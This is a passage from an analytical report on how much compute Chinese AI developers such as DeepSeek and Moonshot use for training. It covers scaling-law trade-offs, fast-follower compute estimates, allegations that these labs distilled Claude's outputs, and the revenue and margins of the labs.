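That is 45 per cent of V4 Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴. Yet DeepSeek reports that the two base models have comparable knowledge, reasoning and coding ability, and that the new one does 5 to 10 per cent better on held-out tests. If those results hold up, DeepSeek matched its largest model within months, using less than half the computing.

DeepSeek may still do large training runs, since it calls V4.1 Flash a starting point for further scaling. It claims the model can complete over 95 per cent of real-world tasks, but concedes that it trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. V4 Flash was also weaker than V4 Pro on knowledge, which DeepSeek attributed to its smaller size. Some abilities apparently still depend on having a bigger model. The next Pro model will be a much better test. If training it takes fewer FLOP than training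 V4 Pro did, efficiency will have shrunk DeepSeek's largest run.

### Small models that take longer to train

Forty-five trillion tokens is a lot of data for a model with 16 billion active parameters. It makes more sense once the cost of serving comes in. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each served token, a model uses over its lifetime:

lifetime FLOP = 6ND + 2NT

Here N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens served. A smaller N reduces both terms, but the developer must raise D to maintain quality. If T is large, it is worth using more compute for training to reduce the compute needed per served token.

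A published scaling law shows how the trade works. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained several hundred dense models and fitted a formula for the loss, the average error in predicting the next token:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant is the error that no model could remove. The other terms are the added error from having too few parameters and too little data. People call this formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team trained to test its conclusions.

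By this formula, the most efficient model for a training run of 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP has 35 billion parameters and is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its parameter penalty is 0.106 and its data penalty is 0.128, for a total of 0.234. A model with 15 billion parameters has a parameter penalty of 0.141, so it needs a data penalty of 0.093 to reach the same total, which takes 10.4 trillion tokens.

| | 35 billion parameters | 15 billion parameters |
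|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 3.3 trillion | 10.4 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 6.9 × 10²³ | 9.4 × 10²³ |
| Serving FLOP per token | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Lifetime FLOP, 1 trillion tokens served | 7.6 × 10²³ | 9.7 × 10²³ |
| Lifetime FLOP, 6 trillion served | 1.11 × 10²⁴ | 1.12 × 10²⁴ |
| Lifetime FLOP, 30 trillion served | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

The smaller model takes 35 per cent more computing to train but 57 per cent less to serve each token, so it uses less computing overall once it has served about 6 trillion tokens. If the larger model had trained on only 2.4 trillion tokens, somewhat fewer than the formula recommends, the smaller model would take about 20 per cent more computing to train. A developer that wants a given quality and expects many users should therefore make its training run larger.

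A developer with a fixed training budget can't do that. It would use the same 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train the 15-billion-parameter model on 7.7 trillion tokens, and accept a slightly worse model, about as good as an efficient run 20 per cent smaller would produce. Making the model cheaper to serve doesn't shrink the training run in either case.

These numbers illustrate the trade-off but don't predict how any current model will perform, because the fit comes from dense models trained with older methods on far less data. In a mixture-of-experts model, the inactive parameters also affect quality, so N can't simply be the number of active parameters. The basic trade-off should still hold, since a model below the most efficient size needs more training compute to reach the same quality.

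DeepSeek's small models fit this pattern. V4 Flash was trained on roughly 2,500 tokens per active parameter and V4.1 Flash on 2,800, compared with about 400 for V3 and 670 for V4 Pro. If DeepSeek had trained V4.1 Flash on only the 32 trillion tokens it used for V4 Flash, the run would have been 29 per cent smaller.

There also seems to be enough demand. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) links to a report that a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash recorded 33.6 trillion tokens of usage in one week of October. At that rate, usage would pass the break-even point in the Chinchilla example in less than two days. That estimate is too short, because AI agents keep resending the same text and a server can reuse its earlier work on it. Moonshot says it reuses earlier work for more than 90 per cent of input tokens in coding. If only a tenth of DeepSeek's weekly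 tokens needed fresh computation, usage would still reach the break-even point in about two weeks.

Other Chinese companies are also releasing models designed to be cheap to run. In November, Baidu released a preview of Ernie 5.5 Flash, which has 280 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, and Tencent released Hy4 flash, which has 224 billion, 12 billion of them active. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, says competition is moving from parameter counts alone towards cost, post-training and compatibility with Chinese chips. If Tencent trained its model on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4.1 Flash, the run took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a sixth of K3's assumed total.

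This is weak evidence about the largest runs, because "flash" is the usual label for the small model in a family. Baidu and Tencent could be training much bigger models at the same time. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is more interesting because the company kept the same base model as in GLM-5.2 and attributed the improvement, which it puts at 50 per cent in coding, mainly to post-training. Z.ai may have decided that pre-training is no longer worthwhile, but its larger model is delayed, so it could equally be improving an old base model while it waits.

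### Strategy or scarcity

If Chinese developers use computing power sparingly as a strategy, they would keep their training runs small even with plenty of chips. Brookings comes closest to this view, describing China's approach as a fundamentally different bet on how AI will shape the future, though it also cites necessity. Anika Somaia, a Google DeepMind employee quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, puts much more weight on scarcity. She says Moonshot built its Mooncake software because it didn't have enough chips.

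A more detailed argument for scarcity concerns the machines that serve finished models. Jason (2026), in *Small by Design or by Default*, noticed in March that the leading Chinese models all had at most about a trillion parameters, and suspected that the companies couldn't afford to serve anything larger. Every chip in a serving group needs its own copy of the parts of the model that all tokens use, plus a slice of the experts. If each chip has memory M, the shared parts make up a fraction d of the model, and the group has n chips, the largest model that fits is:

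maximum parameters = M / (d + (1 − d)/n)

With d at 5 per cent and one byte per parameter, a server with eight 141-gigabyte H200 chips can hold a model of at most about 836 billion parameters. Users' conversations also need memory, and Jason estimates that this lowers the practical limit to around 600 billion. For Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack, which the United States has never cleared for export to China, he puts the practical limit at about 2.1 trillion. On this account, developers hold back in training because they couldn't deploy larger models, and it is convenient for them to believe that greater size doesn't help.

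The limit turned out to be much looser than that. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and K3 has 2.8 trillion. Moonshot stores each of K3's weights in 4 bits, or half a byte, and recommends serving the model on connected groups of at least 64 chips. If those 64 chips each have an H200's memory and d equals K3's active share of 3.7 per cent, the same formula gives a maximum of about 5.4 trillion parameters. K3 therefore fits with nearly half the memory to spare. Jason's limits were probably too low anyway, because he sets d roughly equal to the active share, which includes the chosen experts as well as the shared parts.

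His argument about cost is stronger. Chips in separate servers exchange data far more slowly than chips in one of Nvidia's racks (he puts the gap in total bandwidth at 29 times), which makes a very large model slow and expensive to serve. This gives Chinese developers a reason to limit total parameters, but much less reason to limit training FLOP, because they can keep the total fixed and still train on more tokens or activate more parameters for each token.

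Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has often talked about efficiency, but his remarks have been a poor guide to the size of the company's models. In an interview that seems to date from late 2024, KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*, he expected leading models to gain from larger pre-training for another half to one generation. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, he said scaling was "no longer just about stacking resources" and also depended on computing efficiency, long-term memory and automated collaboration (GMT8 Press, 2026). Four months later, Moonshot released K3, which has nearly three times as many total parameters as K2.

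Efficiency can also increase a company's need for chips. The Decoder cites the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to use more of it in total. If a new model halves the computing needed per token but users request three times as many tokens, serving them would take one and a half times as many chips as before, leaving fewer for the developer's next training run.

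Developers would probably still economize to some extent if the chip shortage ended, since a model that is cheap to serve is useful however many chips a company has. But DeepSeek trained V4 Flash alongside a larger model, and with more chips it would probably train both a smaller and a larger model again.

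## How much compute a fast follower needs

A fast follower can usually reach the leaders' level with less compute than they used, because the leaders have already tried the approaches that don't work. In April 2026 Epoch AI assessed how much less developers with about a tenth of a leading company's computing power would need, using Chinese companies as its main example. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

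### Three ways to save

A follower saves some compute by knowing what works. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it showed that training a model to reason at length was worth the money, and several companies had reasoning models of their own within months. In biology, a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, came close to reproducing it within seven months. Epoch AI estimates that their version took about half as much compute, though it scored 80 per cent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2.

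Followers can also copy methods from published papers, released models, gossip and newly hired staff. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, because the leaders read the same papers and hire from smaller companies too. Copying also takes time. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of release, it might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still have to pay for research despite copying.

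Epoch AI thinks a shortage of chips probably makes followers less inventive than the leaders, because testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of computing. Two of the leaders, OpenAI and Google, developed the transformer (the design behind modern language models), scaling laws and reasoning models. A shortage might in theory have the opposite effect, since trying a risky idea on a small run uses less computing.

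In the original sense of distillation, a weaker model learns the probability that a stronger one gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't normally provide those probabilities, so outsiders train on the text the models produce. Distillation is common and often uncontroversial. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told the US Senate that Google distils its larger Gemini models to make the cheaper Flash versions.

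### What distillation can replace

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
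| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Training the 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a five-thousandth of the compute used for R1. But Alibaba had already pre-trained the Qwen model on its own data, which took far more compute than this last step. Distillation used little compute to replace a late stage of training, but it did not replace pre-training, the largest stage. It can still reduce pre-training compute indirectly if the developer decides that a smaller base model with good distilled data is good enough.

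It is hard to say how much less compute a fast follower needs. Epoch AI interprets the Qwen results as a several-fold reduction in pre-training compute on GPQA and a reduction of several orders of magnitude on MATH, but distrusts the figures because they differ so much. Broader comparisons show smaller reductions. Olmo 3, an openly documented model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, and human voters preferred the full model only about 56 per cent of the time. Small models also tend to do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

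Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. R1 seems to have done better, since it took about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for o1. However, the o1 estimate is speculative, and R1 benefited from everything DeepSeek had learned, invented or copied, as well as from any distillation.

### The allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In a June letter to US senators, it accused Alibaba of doing the same through 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). Anthropic's September report gives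 much larger numbers still, which are listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure given |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
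| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The periods in the table differ, so it is a poor guide to which company did the most distillation. On 8 September three American security agencies also named six Chinese developers and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

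The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February, and Alibaba did not respond to Global Times in June. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that several leading Chinese developers dispute the claim that distillation explains their progress. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to protect its monopoly. Some American companies also objected to the framing. In a July letter, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others asked policymakers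 not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised extraction, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders can't check the account data behind its claims. Even if the counts are right, they don't show how much the data helped. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, estimates the February total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Nearly all of it came from MiniMax and Moonshot. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but doesn't consider it a crucial factor, partly because outputs from a stronger model sometimes make the weaker one worse. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but that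 judgement may be out of date, since DeepSeek's alleged total for two weeks in July is eighty times as large.

Distillation alone still can't explain Kimi K3. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, argued this from K3's results, according to The Decoder, and the amount and timing of the distilled data support his argument. At Lambert's token counts, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges contain between 230 and 575 billion tokens, or 1 to 2 per cent of the 30 trillion assumed for K3's pre-training. According to Caixin Global, the American agencies say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. K3's pre-training was probably over or nearly over when Anthropic released Fable 5, only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3.

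Alibaba's alleged total would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, enough to make up a noticeable part of a pre-training dataset. But many of the exchanges may have been much shorter than Lambert assumes.

### A formula for the follower's run

A follower that is L years behind has to match what the leaders could do L years ago. The leaders' runs were smaller then, and methods have improved since:

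follower's run = frontier run today ÷ (c^L × m^L)

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year (c) and that better methods raise efficiency by a factor of 3 a year (m). Over a lag of seven months, compute grows by a factor of 2.6 and efficiency by 1.9, or about 4.9 together. A follower seven months behind therefore needs about a fifth of the compute of today's frontier run.

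| Assumption changed | Follower's run as a share of today's frontier run |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Lag of four months | 41% |
| Lag of nine months | 13% |
| Lag of 14 months | 4% |
| Frontier compute grows fourfold a year | 23% |
| Frontier compute grows sixfold a year | 19% |
| Methods improve twofold a year | 26% |
| The follower gets none of the newer methods | 39% |
| Distillation saves a further factor of three | 7% |

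How much compute a fast follower needs depends mostly on how far behind the leaders it is willing to be. A developer that accepts a lag of a little over a year could get by with very small training runs, while one that wants to stay within four months needs nearly half the leaders' compute.

The formula requires the training compute of the most capable model, which isn't always the model trained with the most compute. xAI's Grok 3 took almost ninety times as much training compute as R1, yet the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A fifth of the compute used in the largest American run is therefore probably more than a follower needs.

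A better comparison is between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 and the version of R1 that DeepSeek released that May. Epoch AI gives them almost identical index scores (141.6 and 141.8) and estimates their training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So DeepSeek matched the score three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Three months of better methods would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.3, which leaves a factor of about six unexplained. Distillation and unusually good engineering might account for it. Errors in the estimates might too, since the estimate for Claude could be off by up to a factor of ten.

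The formula also gives a rough estimate of the compute Moonshot needed for K3. Epoch AI speculatively puts OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If frontier runs have grown fivefold a year since then, they had reached about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2026, and the formula implies that a follower seven months behind needed about 6 × 10²⁵. That is more than Moonshot's estimated 90-day ceiling of 4.6 × 10²⁵, so on these numbers Moonshot could have wanted all its chips even if it aimed only to follow the frontier.

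A threefold saving from distillation would cut the requirement to about 2 × 10²⁵, very close to the 1.9 × 10²⁵ assumed for K3. The match is partly luck, because the GPT-5 figure, K3's token count and the threefold saving are all guesses. If the run lasted nine months, Moonshot's ceiling would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶, and the run would use less than half of that even without distillation.

A fast follower can use smaller training runs than the frontier developers, but its runs must grow as fast as theirs to keep its lag constant. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, so must the follower's. If it kept its runs the same size and relied only on better methods, it would fall about seven months further behind each year. If its runs grew 2.9-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for Chinese models up to January 2025, it would fall about two and a half months further behind each year.

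A model's ranking can slip quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked K3 third in the world in July 2026. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### How far behind Chinese models are

On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This is a backward-looking lag, the time since the leaders were at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level. It requires a forecast, and it is longer than the backward-looking lag when the follower is losing ground.

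K3's lag behind the US frontier depends on the measure. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary Epoch index score for K3 and found a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or about six months using the fitted trends. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag was one and a half to three months. That index leans towards short coding and agent tasks, which are probably easier for a follower to train for directly. scaling01 expected Moonshot and Z.ai to need eight to nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected partners in April.

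Most later estimates fall in the same range. Tom's Hardware reported that Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind. The outlet's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a single figure of four months from a Mozilla report. Epoch AI compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 and found a gap of six to seven months. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had reached the level of an American one within 93 days, but still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

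Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports the result most favourable to China. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. But a gap in scores doesn't show how many months behind a model is, and it shrinks on any benchmark as the best models approach full marks. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind.

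It's a little surprising that the lag doesn't seem to have grown much since 2023. If Chinese runs had grown 2.9-fold a year against fivefold for the frontier, the formula would predict that the lag grew by about seven months in three years. To keep the lag constant, Chinese developers would have needed another 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year, or about fivefold over the three years. Distillation could have supplied much of that, because it became far more useful in this period. Alternatively, the difference in growth may have been smaller. Epoch AI guesses that the overall gap in computing power hasn't changed much.

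If distillation did hold the lag steady, it may not do so for long. A developer that starts distilling gets a large one-time reduction in the compute it needs. After that, its training runs have to grow with the leaders' again, unless it keeps getting more out of distillation.

### What would break the strategy

A follower can distil a model only once it has access to it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the public got a model of that class only in June, with Fable 5. scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so close to the frontier mainly because American companies were holding back their best models. If so, lags measured on public models understate how far behind followers are, and followers have been learning from models that were already some months old.

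Leaders can also make their outputs harder to collect. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its new safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 per cent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that models built on distillation may not keep their abilities as such defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Interconnects is more doubtful that the defences can hold, because any company that sells access to a model gives others a way to learn from it. Distillers have also adapted quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

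If distillation now cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three and the leaders stopped it completely, the follower would need training runs three times as large to keep its place. Without enough chips for that, its lag would grow by about five months, according to the formula. Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that the lag may grow to about nine months, from between three and six, although that also includes the effect of new limits on renting chips abroad. Better defences against distillation would therefore make Chinese developers want larger runs while those runs become harder to carry out.

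Reinforcement learning also limits how much compute distillation can save, because another model's answers can't replace a model's own attempts. Lambert points out that generating those attempts uses most of the compute in this stage. A distiller can still save on preparation. Anthropic says that the companies it accuses collected tasks to train on, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. But the follower must run the training itself, so if reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the leaders' compute, followers will be able to skip a smaller share of the total.

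The leaders may also start to improve their methods faster than followers can copy them, because they can use more of the best AI systems in their own research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from using AI in research perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If the leaders' methods began to improve sixfold a year while a follower's still improved threefold, the follower would have to enlarge its runs tenfold a year instead of fivefold to keep its lag constant. Followers would also get some of the benefit, since K3 is already among the best models at writing the low-level chip code that makes experiments run faster. But they have fewer chips to run such models on, and they already use many of those chips to serve customers.

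## Whether revenue and open weights can justify a very large run

A developer with enough chips for a larger run still has to decide whether it is worth the cost. Moving from a smaller run to a larger one pays if:

extra gross profit + better funding + strategic value > extra cost of the run

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, which for an AI company is mostly the computing needed to serve its models. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Better funding means investors put in more money or accept a smaller stake for their money. Strategic value covers everything else, such as the customers a strong model brings to a parent company's cloud business. Low revenue is a good reason to expect small training runs only if developers pay for those runs out of gross profit.

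### The price of a run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert training compute into dollars with this formula:

cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assume that an hour on an Nvidia H800 costs between $1.50 and $3.00, but companies that get restricted chips through middlemen may well pay more.

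Moonshot reportedly had about 20,000 chips for Kimi K3. Running them all for 90 days would take 43.2 million chip-hours and cost roughly $65 million to $130 million. The table also shows the cost of the smaller run that K3 would have needed, assuming 30 trillion training tokens, and of two much larger runs, all at 30 per cent utilisation.

| Run | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 on 30 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 18 million | $27–53 million |
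| K3's whole cluster for 90 days | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 43 million | $65–130 million |
| Ten times the whole cluster | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 430 million | $650 million–1.3 billion |
| A hundred times | 4.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 billion | $6.5–13 billion |

The tenfold run would be about the size of Grok 4's. The hundredfold run would need two million chips for 90 days, about as many as China has in total, so chip supply would limit a developer long before cost did. Costs would double at 15 per cent utilisation, the low end of what Denain and Wu assume. The whole research programme behind a model also costs several times as much as its final run.

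Even so, a lack of money doesn't explain why K3's run was no larger. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, running the cluster for the rest of the 90 days would have cost another $38 million to $76 million. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* reports that the company already had more than $1.4 billion in cash when it raised money for K3.

### What the developers earn

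Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong requires companies to have their annual accounts audited, but not their half-year results, so the two companies' latest figures are less certain than their annual ones. MiniMax (2026) labels its half-year results unaudited. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $79.0 million. The figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are private, come from people who talked to reporters.

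| Business | Revenue | Period in 2026 | Annualised revenue in August | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's AI products sold through its cloud | $2.67 billion | July to September | Not given | Company results |
| Alibaba's AI labs and applications | $660 million | July to September | Not given | Company results |
| Z.ai | $142 million | January to June | $1.6 billion | Company figures |
| MiniMax | $117 million | January to June | Over $800 million | Company figures |
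| Moonshot | Unknown | | Over $1 billion | Unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek | About $71 million | January to July | Not given | Press report |
| ByteDance's Doubao | Unknown | | Unknown | None |

The annualised figures look very large beside the published revenue. Z.ai's amounts to $133 million a month, nearly as much as the company earned in the whole first half of the year. 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (roughly, "Moonshot files confidentially for a Hong Kong listing") points out that ARR, the usual abbreviation for such figures, has two meanings. It can mean annual recurring revenue, which traditionally counts only subscriptions, or annual run rate, which scales all recent income up to a full year, including income from one-off projects. Z.ai and MiniMax have not made clear which they mean.

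If Z.ai's sales stayed at their August level until December, its 2026 revenue would be roughly $850 million. Analysts were expecting somewhat less. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* gives a consensus forecast of 4.45 billion yuan ($660 million), and The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* cites a J.P. Morgan note forecasting 5 billion yuan ($750 million). (Zhipu is Z.ai's Chinese name.) So the growth is probably real, but revenue projected from one good month is a poor guide to what a company can spend on training.

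American developers have far more revenue. Anthropic's was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge*. That is 63 times the combined revenue of Z.ai and MiniMax. The tenfold run in the cost table would cost 4 to 8 per cent of Anthropic's half-year revenue, but two and a half to five times the two Chinese companies' combined revenue.

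### Low prices and thin margins

Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3 at launch, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). Z.ai charged $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek $0.87 for V4, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5. To collect $100 million from output alone, Moonshot would have to sell about 7 trillion tokens and DeepSeek about 115 trillion.

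Price competition is severe. The Standard reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot have all been cutting prices, and Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (roughly, "Zhipu's first-half revenue falls short of expectations") cites Bloomberg on start-ups fighting a price war for market share. First-half revenue at Z.ai (Zhipu) was about 30 per cent below analysts' average forecast. MiniMax's was 19 per cent below the $144.5 million forecast given in wallstreet-online's *MiniMax vervierfacht Umsatz*.

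Margins are thin as well. MiniMax had a gross margin of 17.9 per cent in the first half, up from 12.1 per cent a year earlier. Z.ai's fell from 50 to 26.4 per cent, mainly because it now sells mostly through the cloud, where it pays for the computing, instead of installing models on customers' own machines. That fall looks worse than it is, because the cloud business's own gross margin went from negative to positive (杨, 2026, *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%*, a report on Z.ai's half-year loss).

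Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software is a common explanation for all this, and MiniMax's results partly support it. The company earned 60.8 per cent of its first-half revenue outside mainland China, and 卜, in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (a report on the results), says that foreign customers are generally more used to paying for subscriptions. But MiniMax's mainland revenue grew more than fivefold in a year, from $8.6 million to $45.7 million, while its foreign revenue grew a little over threefold. Chinese customers seem to be getting used to paying, at least for MiniMax's products.

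Thin margins raise the revenue that a large run has to bring in, because a company earns back the cost of the run only once its extra sales, multiplied by the gross margin, equal that cost.

| Run | Extra sales needed at MiniMax's margin (17.9%) | At Z.ai's margin (26.4%) | At a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 on 30 trillion tokens | $150–300 million | $100–200 million | $53–107 million |
| K3's whole cluster for 90 days | $360–720 million | $245–490 million | $130–260 million |
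| Ten times the whole cluster | $3.6–7.2 billion | $2.5–4.9 billion | $1.3–2.6 billion |
| A hundred times | $36–72 billion | $25–49 billion | $13–26 billion |

Moonshot's revenue can be used to estimate how long a successful model takes to pay for its training. Its annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, according to people cited in NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026*. If K3 caused the whole increase, it brought in at least $58 million more a month. Moonshot's margin isn't known outside the company, but at Z.ai's margin that would be about $15 million of extra gross profit a month, enough to pay for the assumed run in two to three and a half months. If the research behind K3 raised the total cost to five times that of the run, paying for it would take nine to 17 months. A run ten times the size of the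 whole cluster would take three and a half to seven years to pay for.

No model stays competitive for that long. K3 had already fallen in the rankings by mid-September, although Moonshot's customers evidently didn't leave at once. K3 may also account for less of the growth, because Moonshot's sales had already tripled between early March and mid-June. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of secretly passing some users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own. If that is true, part of the revenue came from reselling another company's model.

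Moonshot expects annualised revenue of $2 billion by the end of 2026. At Z.ai's margin, that would yield $44 million of gross profit a month. A run three times the size of K3's whole cluster, about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would cost between four and nine months of gross profit, which is ambitious but not absurd for an AI developer. A tenfold run would take 15 to 29 months of gross profit, leaving nothing for staff or other research.

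The calculations assume that prices and margins stay the same as models get bigger, which is probably too pessimistic. K3 activates about twice as many parameters per token as V4 Pro, yet Moonshot charged 17 times as much as DeepSeek for output (assuming Gordon's price for V4 is for the Pro version). Some of that difference must be due to K3's higher memory needs and DeepSeek's unusually low prices. But NDTV Profit credits the model's size with helping Moonshot stand out in a crowded market. 钛媒体's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征* (a June report on Moonshot's valuation and revenue) says better models had already let the company raise its prices. Training a very large model may be one of the few ways a developer can avoid the price war.

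Thin margins also make it cheaper to move chips from serving customers to training. If serving earns a 26.4 per cent gross margin, a training run that displaces paying customers costs the developer $1.36 in lost sales for each dollar of computing it uses. At a 50 per cent margin, it would cost $2. These figures exclude later sales lost if customers leave for good, a risk Moonshot took when it stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's launch.

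### When anyone can host the model

Open weights make it harder to recover the cost of training. Suppose it costs $1 to serve a batch of tokens and the developer charges $1.40, hoping to pay for its training run with the difference. A hosting company that downloads the weights has no training run to pay for, so it can charge $1.10 and still make money. The developer must then cut its price or lose the customer. With enough hosts competing, the price falls towards the cost of serving.

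Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July, so it was the sole supplier for only 11 days. It protected itself with a licence that requires any company hosting K3 commercially to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once the company's revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. NDTV Profit reports that Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a 30 per cent share of revenue.

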